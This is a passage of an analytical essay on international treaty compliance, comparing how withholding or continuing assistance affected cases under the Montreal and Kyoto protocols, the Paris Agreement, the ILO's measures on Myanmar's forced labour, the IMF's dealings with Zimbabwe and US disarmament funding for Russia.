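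Assistance can also help a state do what the treaty forbids. Using data on IAEA technical cooperation projects since 1972, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle covers the production and handling of reactor fuel, and some of the same processes can make material for bombs. Brown and Kaplow argue that this help made weapons programmes cheaper. Interest in weapons could also have led to the help, because a government that already wants them has good reason to ask for it.

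Hymans (2011) doubts that civil nuclear cooperation usually brings developing countries closer to a bomb. He argues that it may often "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of their capacity to build weapons, because of who gains power from it. His argument is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's finding, since they studied whether states sought weapons and he was concerned with whether states became able to build them.

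A treaty body should not exempt everything it calls technical assistance from suspension. Help with fuel production is a reward, but training officials to keep accurate records of nuclear material helps a state comply, since inspectors need those records to check that none is missing. The treaty body could suspend the fuel help and continue the training.

### Officials who favour compliance

The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but governments are often divided, as Norway's was over air pollution. Compliance assistance tends to go to the officials who carry out a treaty, who are often the most committed to it. If the treaty body suspends the assistance, these officials may lose staff and influence, while any ministry that opposed compliance loses nothing.

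A suspension could then make complying politically harder and less likely to succeed. A threat may have the opposite effect, because officials who favour the treaty can use it to warn their colleagues about what the country stands to lose. Once the treaty body has carried out the threat, they can no longer give that warning, but they can still argue for getting the benefits back.

Other officials may cause the breach by doing less than they could. Suspending the country's vote or a trade privilege may hardly affect them. It might still prompt their superiors to watch them more closely, but that takes staff, whose salaries the suspended assistance may have been paying. Trained inspectors who lose their salaries may also take other jobs, so the state's capacity can stay low for years after the treaty body restores the money.

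## Ozone and climate agreements that combined assistance with suspension

Members of the Montreal Protocol paid poorer members to comply and could stop the payments. In the protocol's early years, a treaty body attached conditions to assistance that states needed.

### Missing data and the threat to Mauritania

Each member of the Montreal Protocol must report a baseline figure for every controlled chemical, which the other members use to measure its later cuts, and must then report new figures every year. In 1991, four years after governments signed the protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their annual use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered. An expert group found that most of the rest were developing countries, which Chayes and Chayes describe as mostly unable to comply without technical help.

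Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, followed these cases for the next few years. Fifty-one developing countries and nine others had overdue baseline figures by 1994. Some rich members had trouble too. Italy's bureaucracy delayed its report, and the European Community struggled to track trade between its members without revealing business secrets.

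The protocol's Multilateral Fund, to which industrialised members contribute, paid for consultants to gather the figures and for projects to improve later reporting. The committee that handles breaches also invited the worst offenders to explain themselves. Nine countries received invitations in 1993 and six came. Five countries brought their figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Victor thinks the invitations worked as a deadline, but only where the data were fairly easy to supply. He gives the fund more of the credit, because every developing country with a long-standing programme under it had reported its baseline by the time he wrote.

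In 1994 the members also threatened to cut off funding. A developing country would lose it if the country still had no baseline figures a year after the fund had approved its national programme and the country had carried out a project to build up its staff and institutions. Mauritania had repeatedly failed to report, so the committee soon recommended under this rule that the members withdraw the status that entitled it to funding and to ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals. Mauritania sent its figures within days, before the members could vote.

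The members offered help, allowed time for it to work, and only then threatened to take it away. The threat got Mauritania to send its figures within a few days, so by then it was probably able to produce them but had not made doing so a priority. The figures may not have been accurate, however, since the protocol accepted estimates and nobody had formally challenged the accuracy of any member's data.

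The threat also covered only baseline data. Annual reports stayed chronically late, and in 1995 about half the members had not yet reported for 1993. Victor suggested extending the threat to annual data after a delay of two or three years, but he wanted the members to use it sparingly. The threat had no effect on countries that received no money from the fund, and it was a blunt way to treat a government that was trying to comply. Some developing countries might also respond to a loss of funding by making the chemicals outside the treaty.

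### How a case reaches the members

Under the procedure in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start when one member complains about another, when the secretariat raises a problem it finds in the data, or when a state reports itself. A state accused by another member has at least three months to reply. The case then goes to the committee, whose ten members are elected for two-year terms.

The committee has to identify the "possible causes" of a breach as well as the facts. This makes motive relevant, which it is not under the general law of state responsibility. The state concerned can join the discussion but cannot help draft the recommendations. The full meeting of the members then decides what to do, drawing on the list of assistance, cautions and suspension.

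Norway and some other governments had wanted a tougher system. Many developing countries resisted because they had joined largely to escape the protocol's ban on trading the chemicals with non-members, and they did not know how they would meet the protocol's requirements. The United States also lost enthusiasm because it regarded its payments to the Multilateral Fund as voluntary and did not want a committee to find it in breach for missing one.

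Victor argues that the strictness of the ozone rules made some governments reluctant to accept a strong procedure for handling noncompliance, partly because negotiators had settled the rules first and left the procedure for later. Governments that doubted they could comply had a strong reason to weaken the procedure. This complicates the enforcement account, which holds that governments should attach stronger penalties to stricter rules.

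### Russia's missed deadline

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and supplied at least twenty other countries. It also inherited the treaty duties of an industrialised state and, within a month of the Soviet collapse, ratified an amendment that tightened them. It had to stop making and using the main chemicals by 1 January 1996.

In May 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline and that Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine might too. It asked for up to five more years. Russia had kept within the earlier limits, but *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) reports that Russia itself attributed this to its industrial slump. Factories still used the old chemicals, and substitutes were expensive imports.

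Russian officials argued that the Soviet Union had made the original promise, and that the law had to take its collapse into account as an event beyond anyone's control. Nobody examined these arguments in detail. Werksman doubts that the officials meant to have them tested, and thinks their purpose was to win sympathy. The committee treated Russia's statement as a self-reported breach, which put the case on the facilitative track, and refused to change the deadline for one country.

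The members met in Vienna in December 1995 and adopted a plan that mixed help with restrictions. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* recommends international funding for Russia, but makes payment "contingent on the settlement" of any questions the committee might have about Russia's reports or conduct. It also allows Russia to export the chemicals to certain other former Soviet states, provided those states do not sell them on.

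The decision permitted some exports, which implied that others were forbidden, but it did not specify which. Several developing countries had pushed for a wider ban, which would have benefited them because they competed with Russia for sales in the developing world. Russia objected strongly and demanded a vote. It argued that the members had to follow the list of measures in order, with assistance first and cautions next, before they could restrict its trade. The secretariat replied that a single objection did not prevent a consensus, and the decision passed.

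Russia complied with at least part of it. From July 1996 it stopped exporting the chemicals to industrialised countries outside the former Soviet group, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*.

### Funding in stages

Because Russia counted as industrialised, the Multilateral Fund could not pay for its conversion. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, paid instead, and the World Bank managed the grants. The GEF would not pay for new ozone projects in Russia unless the committee approved of Russia's plans.

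This condition led Russia to supply its baseline data, which the committee needed to approve the plan on which the funding depended. The committee had repeatedly asked for the data, or even for estimates, for years and had received neither in full.

The GEF divided the grant into three parts. It approved the second part in principle but held back the money until Russia had satisfactorily answered a list of questions from the committee. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts the final amounts at about $6.3 million, $18.8 million and $27.2 million. Most of the money paid for new equipment in factories that made aerosols and refrigerators.

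Paying in stages also let the funders correct a mistake. They had planned to help the firms that used CFCs but not the producers, and firms were slow to convert while cheap CFCs were still on sale. The World Bank therefore arranged a separate scheme to buy out the producers, and the GEF moved part of the grant's third instalment into it.

UNEP's *Decision X/26*, from 1998, contains wording that the members went on to use for many other countries. It applies all three kinds of measure at once:

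- As long as Russia kept to the dated commitments in its plan and reported falling figures each year, the others would treat it "in the same manner as a Party in good standing", and it would continue to receive assistance.
- The decision itself served as a formal caution.
- If Russia fell behind, the members would consider suspending rights. The one measure that the decision describes is stopping the supply of the CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) that were the subject of the breach.

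Russia was in breach throughout this period, so the members were deciding separately whether a state was complying and whether it deserved help. Help depended on progress along an agreed path. A government that was trying could keep its funding for years without meeting the treaty's limits, but it would have no assurance of funding if it stopped trying.

The threatened penalty, cutting off a country's supply of a banned chemical, is also unusual because it would bring the country closer to compliance while hurting the firms that use the chemical. Most sanctions take away something unrelated to the breach, or something the state needs to end it. The threat was less suited to Russia, which made its own CFCs, than to the importing countries that later received the same warning.

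### How Russian production ended

UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000, but the members did not carry out their threat. World Bank figures show Russian production rising from about 14,200 tons in 1998 to 18,800 in 1999 and 29,000 in 2000, weighted by each chemical's damage to the ozone layer.

By then ten governments and the GEF had promised $26.2 million to buy out the producers, most of it as compensation for seven firms, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Russia closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000. The firms received the money after inspectors confirmed the closures, edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports, and the World Bank was to keep checking the plants for five years. Figures for 2001 confirmed that Russia had stopped making and using the main chemicals.

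The rise in output before the closure looks like the moral hazard that worried Downs, since the prospect of compensation gave the firms a reason to stay in business. They may also have been building up stocks before the ban or selling more as the economy recovered, and the production figures fit all three explanations. Paying only after closure at least meant that a firm could not take the money and keep producing.

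Russia had asked for five more years to complete the phase-out and took five, although the members never formally granted the extension. The trade restrictions and the conditions on funding did not make Russia finish sooner than it had proposed, but they may have prevented a longer delay. It is also hard to argue that the money sped up the phase-out, because the assessment panel that advised the members had expected Russia to be up to four years late without financial help. The panel noted that doing nothing might even bring the phase-out forward by putting firms that depended on CFCs out of business, though thousands of jobs would be lost. The grants therefore served partly to make the phase-out less painful. Their effect on CFC production is clearer, because output was growing until the plants shut.

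Russia's breach came partly from incapacity and partly from unwillingness. The government was short of money, and many factories could not have afforded to convert. But Russia had also hoped to earn foreign currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad, and its producers had customers. The export limits targeted this incentive without making compliance harder, since no country needs to export CFCs in order to stop using them.

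Stopping the grants altogether would have been riskier. As one Russian environmental agency after another shrank and withdrew from ozone work, project money paid for administering the regulations and reporting to the treaty body. If the funders had ended all payments over a late report, they would have stopped funding the people who wrote the reports. The World Bank judged the project a success but rated the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory, and it doubted whether the government would continue this work after the grant ended.

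Assistance sometimes also showed that a firm was unwilling to comply. A maker of medical aerosols accepted new equipment, did not pay its agreed share of the costs, and said it would keep using the old propellant for the time being. The World Bank considered at least part of the funding for the equipment recoverable, and it could make this judgement without affecting the funding of other factories.

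### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. It gave each country a number of units, with one unit allowing one ton of emissions. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare units to one that emitted more. The members set up a compliance committee that separated assistance from enforcement, with ten people in each of its two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice and could arrange assistance. The enforcement branch judged whether industrialised countries had kept within their limits, counted their emissions properly and met the conditions for trading.

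A country that exceeded its limit had 100 days after the final review of its emissions to buy the units it lacked. If it still fell short, the enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period, so an excess of 10 million tons would lead to a deduction of 13 million. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance. It would lose the income from selling units, because it could no longer sell them, but it could still buy them to make up its shortfall.

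Failing to meet the conditions for trading had a harsher result. A country without a reliable system for counting its emissions could neither buy nor sell units. This protected the other members, since units are worthless if nobody knows how much the seller has emitted.

Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights, which the enforcement branch suspended in April 2008. Greece had moved responsibility for its emissions inventory from one institution to another, and expert reviewers doubted that the new arrangement could produce reliable figures. Greece submitted a plan, reviewers visited in September, and the branch restored the country's rights in November. The branch later suspended several other countries.

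| Country | What the enforcement branch objected to | Suspended | Restored | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Unreliable inventory system | April 2008 | November 2008 | Administrative capacity |
| Croatia | Extra tons added to its emissions baseline | November 2009 | February 2012 | Disagreement about the rules |
| Bulgaria | Weak inventory system | June 2010 | February 2011 | Administrative capacity |
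| Ukraine | Weak inventory system | October 2011 | March 2012 | Administrative capacity |

Croatia believed that an earlier decision by the members of the parent climate convention entitled it to the extra tons. It appealed, then dropped the appeal and accepted the lower figure. This was a real dispute about what the rules meant, and the suspension gave Croatia a reason to concede.

The other three cases do not fit either school well. Managerial theorists would have expected a country with a weak inventory system to need help, and each country fixed the problem after a penalty. But these were small administrative failures that a government could repair in under a year by hiring staff and settling who was responsible. Bulgaria and Ukraine also had a lot to gain from reinstatement, because their emissions had collapsed along with heavy industry after 1990 and they had large surpluses to sell.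 Suspension worked on incapacity here because the remedy was cheap and did not depend on emissions trading, the benefit the countries had lost. If suspension had lasted until the end of the period, it could have stopped a country with a shortfall from buying the units it needed.

The facilitative branch did much less. In 2006 South Africa, speaking for the developing countries, asked it to look into fifteen industrialised countries with overdue reports, but for most of them the branch could not agree on whether to act.

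### Canada's exit

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. The government could have complied by buying units, which it estimated would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Instead, in December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal from the protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended, so the enforcement branch never had to rule on Canada's emissions.

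This was unwillingness, since a rich country with capable officials had decided that complying was not worth it. The penalty could do little to change that, because a deduction from the next allowance matters only to a country that accepts another limit, and any country that expects a deduction can bargain for a looser limit to offset it. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the members never adopted one. The second set of limits did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

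The countries that stayed in the treaty met their first limits, though some did so only by buying emission units, and the enforcement branch never imposed the deduction. The threat of it may have helped, but many of these countries had limits well above their emissions, and the country facing the largest bill withdrew. This is closer to what Downs and colleagues would predict for a treaty whose penalties are too weak to enforce its deepest commitments.

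### The Paris committee

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target but has no legal duty to achieve it. The agreement has a single compliance committee of twelve experts, which must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. This approach fits the trend away from suspending members' rights that *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* describes.

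The committee can open a case itself when a country fails to submit a required plan or report. It needs the country's consent to take up serious and persistent flaws in the information the country reports, and it cannot judge whether a target is ambitious enough. It can discuss the problem with the government, help it approach funding bodies, recommend a plan of action or publish a finding that the document is missing. In its early years the committee dealt mainly with missing documents.

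The Paris Agreement's lack of penalties has not led its members to report on time. New national climate plans were due in February 2025, and only about 13 of the 195 members met the deadline. By the end of September, 64 had submitted one. A shortage of staff may explain some of the delays, but the European Union, which has plenty of staff, did not submit its plan until November, after its governments had argued about the target.

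The Paris approach was meant to keep countries in the agreement by requiring less of them, but the United States still left for the second time in January 2026. Although penalties may have hastened Canada's departure from Kyoto, the US withdrawals show that governments can also leave an agreement that has no penalties.

### Whether the ozone cuts were shallow

Managerial theorists often cite the Montreal Protocol as a success for assistance and patience. Downs and colleagues reply that compliance was easy because the protocol required little. They cite the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that it may not have achieved much more than countries would have without an agreement. They also quote James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it recorded cuts that polluters were "voluntarily prepared" to make. Most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before the protocol was ratified.

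Some of Victor's evidence supports them. Most rich countries passed laws that phased out the main chemicals faster than the protocol required. Early cuts are ambiguous evidence, though, because firms expecting a treaty may start to adjust before it binds them. The members also made the protocol much stricter after 1987, so a claim about the first version does not establish how deep the later ones were.

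Smuggling is a sign that the later rules went against what some people wanted to do. Victor compares the value of some banned chemicals to that of illegal drugs. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports from Russia and Estonia into the European Union in 1994 equalled the EU's entire permitted production that year. Russia's output in 2000 suggests that its producers would not have stopped on their own. The protocol was probably shallow for countries whose companies already had substitutes to sell and deep for those whose companies did not. The members had to use both money and threats with the second group.

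Enforcement also mattered more than the managerial account suggests. Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the Multilateral Fund and to the threat of trade sanctions against outsiders. Because of that threat, Hathaway and Shapiro count the protocol as a case of outcasting. Victor also finds that the committee's gentle methods worked better because they were backed by a "hard" threat, much as Tallberg found in the EU. In the difficult cases, Mauritania and Russia, the threat was to funding. Neither country lost its assistance permanently, so these cases are better evidence for threatening to withdraw assistance than for withdrawing it.

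The cost of compliance may explain more of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements than their procedures do. Donors paid $26.2 million to close an industry that had about half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. Canada alone faced costs in the billions for missing its Kyoto limit. When compliance costs as little as it did in the ozone case, other members can afford to pay for it, and the threat needed to back up the payment can be small.

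Apart from its procedure, the ozone treaty had an advantage that few treaties share, because some large companies stood to profit if everyone complied. Bell (1997), in *Developing a Culture of Compliance in the International Environmental Regime*, points out that a fairly small number of manufacturers made the chemicals. The large companies that had given them up and developed substitutes wanted to be sure that nobody else took over the old market, so they had a commercial reason to watch for cheating. Bell suspects that their interest also helps explain how much money was available for assistance.

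## When technical assistance itself was cut off: Myanmar, Zimbabwe and Russia

Unlike the ozone cases, three other disputes show what happens when help stops, at least in part. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that oversees treaties on working conditions, ended most of its technical cooperation with Myanmar in 1999. The IMF suspended its technical assistance to Zimbabwe in 2002 over unpaid debts. That year the United States also held up new money for its weapons programmes in Russia, including money to destroy chemical weapons that a treaty obliged Russia to destroy.

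### Forced labour in Myanmar

Myanmar had joined the Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which commits the ILO members that join it to suppress forced labour. But it still had two laws from 1907, the Village Act and the Towns Act, that let officials requisition workers and punish anyone who refused. ILO supervisors had raised concerns about this since 1962. In 1996 twenty-five workers' delegates to the ILO's annual conference filed a formal complaint, and a commission of inquiry reported two years later.

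The first inquiry found forced labour throughout the country. *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar*, the ILO's 2023 report from a second inquiry, describes how the system had worked. The army or a senior official sent a village head an order stating how many people to supply or what work to finish, and the village head picked the households. Troops also rounded people up themselves. Villagers carried loads for soldiers, worked in army camps and built roads and railways. Those who refused or worked slowly risked extortion, beatings, torture or death.

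The breach was wilful, since the authorities were imposing the forced labour themselves and needed no foreign help to stop. But the first inquiry had also told Myanmar to amend the two laws and to prosecute officials who broke the ban. Prosecutions require investigators, working courts and a safe way for victims to complain, so outside help could still be useful.

The government was slow to act. In February 1999 it told the ILO that it had already reviewed the two laws several times, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. In May it temporarily suspended the power to requisition labour, but the ILO's supervisory committees saw no effect on the army's conduct. The inquiry had already found that officials seemed to take this power for granted and seldom referred to either law.

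### The exception in the 1999 resolution

In June 1999 the conference resolved that Myanmar "should cease to benefit from any technical cooperation or assistance", except direct help to immediately carry out the inquiry's recommendations (ILO, 1999). The conference also stopped inviting Myanmar to ILO meetings, except those held solely to secure compliance. In the capacity model's terms, the ILO suspended benefits that serve as rewards and exempted assistance with compliance.

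A year later the conference used Article 33 of the ILO's constitution for the first time. It lets the ILO's governing body recommend whatever action it thinks will make a state carry out an inquiry's recommendations. The conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure that the country could not use them to continue forced labour. Sixteen governments voted against, thirteen of them Asian, including Myanmar. They did so mainly because they preferred dialogue and technical cooperation to a punishment that would isolate the country, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025), a statement by a regional trade union federation.

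The exception allowed the ILO to combine some enforcement with some assistance. Its staff went to Myanmar in May and October 2000 to help the authorities carry out the recommendations, and in October the government for the first time prohibited all authorities, including the army, from using forced labour.

A high-level ILO team visited in 2001 and found that the new rules imposing the prohibition "seem to have little if any impact". Nobody had faced criminal charges under them. A prosecution could begin only if the victim complained to the police or a court, and most people were too afraid of reprisals to do so. The team suggested appointing an independent person to receive complaints and investigate them.

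Myanmar let the ILO station a liaison officer in the country from May 2002. According to an ILO document reproduced in the VOA's *Text of ILO Agreement With Burma* (2002), an ILO mission had left without settling the matter, and had pointed out to the labour minister that three weeks remained before the governing body met. The government then sent a delegation to Geneva. The approaching meeting seems to have prompted action, as it did in the ozone cases.

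Relations then got worse. In 2003 a court sentenced three people to death for high treason after they had been in contact with the ILO, though the government said the following year that the sentences had been commuted on appeal. In February 2005 another high-level mission cut its visit short because, according to Scoop's *Myanmar*, the authorities had not arranged the meetings it needed with the country's leaders. The conference demanded immediate talks in 2006, and in February 2007 the government and the ILO agreed on a complaints system.

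Anyone living in Myanmar could now take a complaint of forced labour to the liaison officer, who assessed it in confidence and passed credible cases to a group of senior officials. The officer could follow up with complainants to check that nobody had retaliated against them. Few came forward at first, but the number grew as people learned about the law and became less afraid. In June 2012 the government told the ILO that the army had disciplined 166 of its personnel for forced labour and under-age recruitment. It also reported action under the criminal code against 28 officers and 142 other officials. These are the government's own figures, but there had been no prosecutions in 2001.

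Myanmar therefore gained some capacity to deal with forced labour while under suspension. If the ILO had stopped all its help in 1999, it could not have sent the missions that led to the liaison office. Richard Horsey, who ran the complaints system as the ILO's representative, describes the episode in *Ending Forced Labour in Myanmar*, and his publisher calls it a rare success in influencing that government.

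The country probably fell behind in other areas of labour policy. From 2011 the ILO helped it settle labour disputes, strengthen its institutions and get employers, unions and officials to negotiate, which suggests the kinds of help it had been missing.

### Why the ILO lifted its measures

In 2011 Myanmar's ruling military council dissolved itself and a government took office under a new constitution. Parliament repealed the Village Act and the Towns Act in February 2012, and a month later it made forced labour punishable by prison. It had also passed a law allowing independent trade unions. ILO staff had helped to draft that law, although the conference had not yet lifted the 1999 restriction. The inquiry's recommendations did not cover unions, but the 2001 team had argued that strong unions would help victims to complain, and the ILO may have justified the work on that basis.

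The conference lifted most of the measures in June 2012. According to VietnamPlus' *ILO lifts sanctions on Myanmar*, the conference also said that the ILO and its members should offer Myanmar the technical assistance it needed. The recommendation to review dealings with Myanmar stayed in place until June 2013. The ILO cited new laws, better enforcement and the government's commitment to further efforts as its reasons. It did not find that forced labour had ended, and in 2019 one of its committees was still concerned about its use by the army and civilian officials.

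The loss of technical cooperation probably contributed little to this. The restriction had been in force for more than a decade when parliament repealed the two laws, within about a year of the change of government. Western countries had also imposed much heavier economic sanctions. VietnamPlus' *ILO lifts remaining sanctions on Myanmar* reports that the labour ministry welcomed the prospect of more trade and investment when the last ILO measures ended. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) argues that the ILO depends on outsiders for enforcement because it has so little power of its own.

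The complaints system did not result from the change of government, however, because the old military government had agreed to it four years earlier. A mixture of pressure and continued help is the more likely cause, although the treason convictions show how reluctantly the authorities cooperated.

### Action against Myanmar in 2025

The ILO's complaints agreement with Myanmar expired at the end of 2018. A national committee was supposed to take over handling complaints, but it did not meet until July 2020. The army seized power in February 2021. Years of ILO assistance had helped to produce better laws and a complaints procedure, but could not protect either from a government that wanted forced labour.

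After the second inquiry reported, the conference used Article 33 against Myanmar again on 5 June 2025. It had used the article only once in between, against Belarus in 2023. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, the resolution asks governments, employers and unions to review and suspend dealings with the regime, including technical cooperation, trade and investment. It is not binding. Eleven Media's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reports that Myanmar's labour ministry called the resolution politically motivated and said it would not affect any business.

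The ILO does not recognise the military authorities as Myanmar's government, which makes it easier to separate them from the people it wants to help. In a statement to the governing body in March 2026, the EU accused the authorities of "deliberate non-compliance" and welcomed the ILO's continued support for workers, employers and communities (European Union, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session*, 2026). ITUC-Asia Pacific thinks technical cooperation with the regime itself is impossible while it arrests and tortures union leaders.

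The authorities can still obstruct this help. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that in November 2025 the governing body had to call on them to leave the ILO's bank account unrestricted and make it possible for its staff to get visas. It also asked for a system to document violations. By the following spring the authorities had released some detained unionists, with the EU counting three in October and nine in February. The governing body considered these releases well short of credible progress.

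Cutting off help is unusual even for the ILO. In the same period, its governing body considered a complaint that Guatemala was violating union rights and asked for more technical assistance. It also pressed Venezuela, where it saw serious violations, to let the ILO provide help.

### Zimbabwe's debts to the IMF

Zimbabwe stopped repaying its IMF loans on time in mid-February 2001. It owed money to the IMF's general account and to a trust that lends to poor countries on easy terms. The IMF responded in steps.

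| Measure | Date | Overdue debt |
|---|---|---|
| No further loans | September 2001 | $53 million |
| Declaration of noncooperation, and technical assistance suspended | June 2002 | $132 million |
| Voting rights suspended | June 2003 | $233 million |
| Expulsion procedure begun | December 2003 | $295 million by June 2004 |

The first three debt figures come from IMF announcements (2001, 2002 and 2003). The last is from SADOCC's *IMF grants 6-month reprieve on expulsion* (2004).

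A member therefore loses technical assistance, which at the IMF means advice and training on matters such as tax collection and central banking, after it loses the right to borrow but before it loses the right to vote. This order is strange if the aim is to get the money back, because a government does not need a vote to repay its debts but may struggle to repay them without a working tax office. The order may have more to do with procedure, since suspending a member's vote requires 70 per cent of the IMF's total voting power.

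In June 2002 the IMF said the declaration was meant to encourage policies that would let Zimbabwe pay. It added that unpaid debts hurt the other members by making it harder for the IMF to help countries in difficulty. It did not accuse Zimbabwe of misusing the assistance. Zimbabwe had made small payments, $1.6 million in 2001 and $3 million in the first half of 2002, but its arrears kept growing. The IMF also offered to help the government design better policies, so it kept giving general advice while it suspended the more practical help.

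From 1985, according to the IMF's *Payments Arrears to the Fund*, the IMF looked for ways to get countries to repay without creating a moral hazard for other members. It first refused new loans to any country in arrears, and later moved to a case-by-case approach that rewarded cooperation. In 2001 an IMF review proposed stricter procedures for arrears to the trust, and Zimbabwe soon built up large arrears of this kind.

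### Whether Zimbabwe could have paid

The IMF's *Zimbabwe 2001 Article IV Consultation* (2002) blamed the country's crisis mainly on bad economic policies and a general breakdown in the rule of law during the government's seizure and redistribution of land, which began in 2000. It forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent in 2001. According to the IMF (2003), by 2003 output had fallen by a third in four years and two thirds of the population needed food aid. A government in that position has very little foreign currency to spare, but Zimbabwe's government had caused much of the crisis itself.

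Neither cheating nor incapacity fully explains Zimbabwe's arrears. It probably could not have paid everything it owed in 2002, but it probably could have paid more if it had chosen other policies two years earlier. Weak institutions were not the main reason it fell behind. The IMF said the crisis was eroding them, along with investment and jobs, and training tax officials would not have raised $132 million quickly.

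In the year after the IMF suspended technical assistance to Zimbabwe, the country's arrears to the IMF rose by 62 per cent, measured in special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account. Zimbabwe resumed some payments after the IMF began the process of expelling it, and in July 2004 the IMF cited those payments when it postponed a decision for six months. Expulsion would have damaged Zimbabwe's standing with other lenders, so the threat of it put more pressure on the government than the loss of technical assistance did.

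By 2007 Zimbabwe's remaining arrears were to the trust. The IMF kept technical assistance suspended that year because Zimbabwe's policies and payments were getting worse. It told the government to free prices and the exchange rate, and to move the central bank's spending on the government's behalf into the ordinary budget.

In February 2009, after hyperinflation had destroyed Zimbabwe's currency, President Robert Mugabe's party began sharing power with the opposition. Three months later the IMF restored technical assistance on tax, payment systems, banking supervision, emergency lending to banks, and the central bank's governance and accounts. The IMF (2009) said it did so because Zimbabwe was cooperating much better on economic policy and because "severe capacity constraints" put the government's plan to stabilise the economy at serious risk.

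Zimbabwe still owed the trust $133 million and was the only country with long-standing arrears to it. The IMF had decided that the government was now trying and needed technical assistance before it could pay, much as a managerial theorist would have advised. It protected itself by limiting the assistance to four areas and planning to review the decision every six months. Zimbabwe cleared its arrears to the trust in 2016.

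The technical assistance that the IMF restored to Zimbabwe in 2009 was closely related to what it had demanded in 2007. For example, a central bank that has to stop spending on the government's behalf needs proper accounts, and for nearly seven years the IMF had withheld training in how to keep them. That may have mattered little while the government was using the central bank to pay its bills and had no wish to stop. No one can say how much of the weakness in 2009 came from the missing assistance, because hyperinflation and the departure of skilled staff would have wrecked most institutions anyway. The suspension mattered more once the government had changed its mind, and the IMF then ended it within months.

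### American money for Russian disarmament

Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it, in 1991 to help secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. It was a United States programme and not part of any treaty. Dunworth points out that a state that has to destroy a stockpile may get help from another state or through a body such as the OPCW. Russia got much of its help from the United States, and American law determined when the money could be released.

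A 1993 law required the president to certify each year that Russia was "committed" to a list of standards, including complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. President Clinton always did so, but in early 2002 the Bush administration became the first to refuse. According to *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002), its reasons included Russia's reluctance to open its military biological sites and doubts about whether it had declared all its chemical weapons. American officials also thought Russia's plan for destroying those weapons was inadequate.

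Clinton's officials had shared many of these worries. One of them, Elisa Harris, explained that every agency concerned had nevertheless judged President Yeltsin's government to be committed to its obligations. The two administrations therefore drew opposite conclusions about Russia's intentions from similar facts. Russia denied any breach and said that Washington had offered no "concrete facts". It wanted to settle any questions through existing consultations, and no treaty body ruled on the dispute.

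The refusal blocked new spending by the Defense, State and Agriculture departments. They could still spend money already committed to contracts, so the effect grew as contracts ran out. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) lists the work affected: dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers, securing nuclear weapons, finding peaceful research for weapons scientists, and improving export controls. The Energy Department's work to secure nuclear material was unaffected because the law did not apply to it. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that nearly a third of the programme's activities in Russia shut down and that there were no new contracts for six months.

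Administration officials told Carnegie that the freeze was temporary and meant to send Russia "a message", and they were already asking Congress for the power to waive the condition. Bush signed a waiver on 7 August 2002, which released more than $300 million (Boyd, 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*). The waiver expired at the end of September. In November Congress let the president waive the general conditions for three years.

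Congress acted because the freeze was also hurting the United States. Senator Richard Lugar called it "a dangerous situation" and warned that an annual certification could halt the work for more than six months each year. Nothing suggests that Russia had done anything in the meantime to resolve the American complaints.

### The plant at Shchuch'ye

The money for destroying chemical weapons faced extra conditions and a longer delay. The United States was helping Russia build a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, where 5,400 tons of nerve agent lay in a group of barns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms*. Much of the agent was in almost two million artillery shells and other munitions, small enough for a thief to carry.

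Congress refused money for the plant in fiscal year 2000, although Clinton had certified Russia. *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye* (Kucia, 2002) describes the conditions Congress added for 2001. The defense secretary had to certify, among other things, that Russia had declared its whole stockpile and would commit at least $25 million a year of its own money to the plant. The Pentagon could not certify this, so it could not spend the $50 million that Congress set aside for 2002 either.

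Asking Russia to pay a share was a reasonable guard against moral hazard. Requiring a full declaration was harder to defend as a condition for this help. If Russia was hiding some weapons, stopping work on the plant did not reveal them and left the declared ones intact. *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction* (Kucia, 2002) quotes Representative John Spratt as saying that, whether or not Russia had declared everything, "there's nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks".

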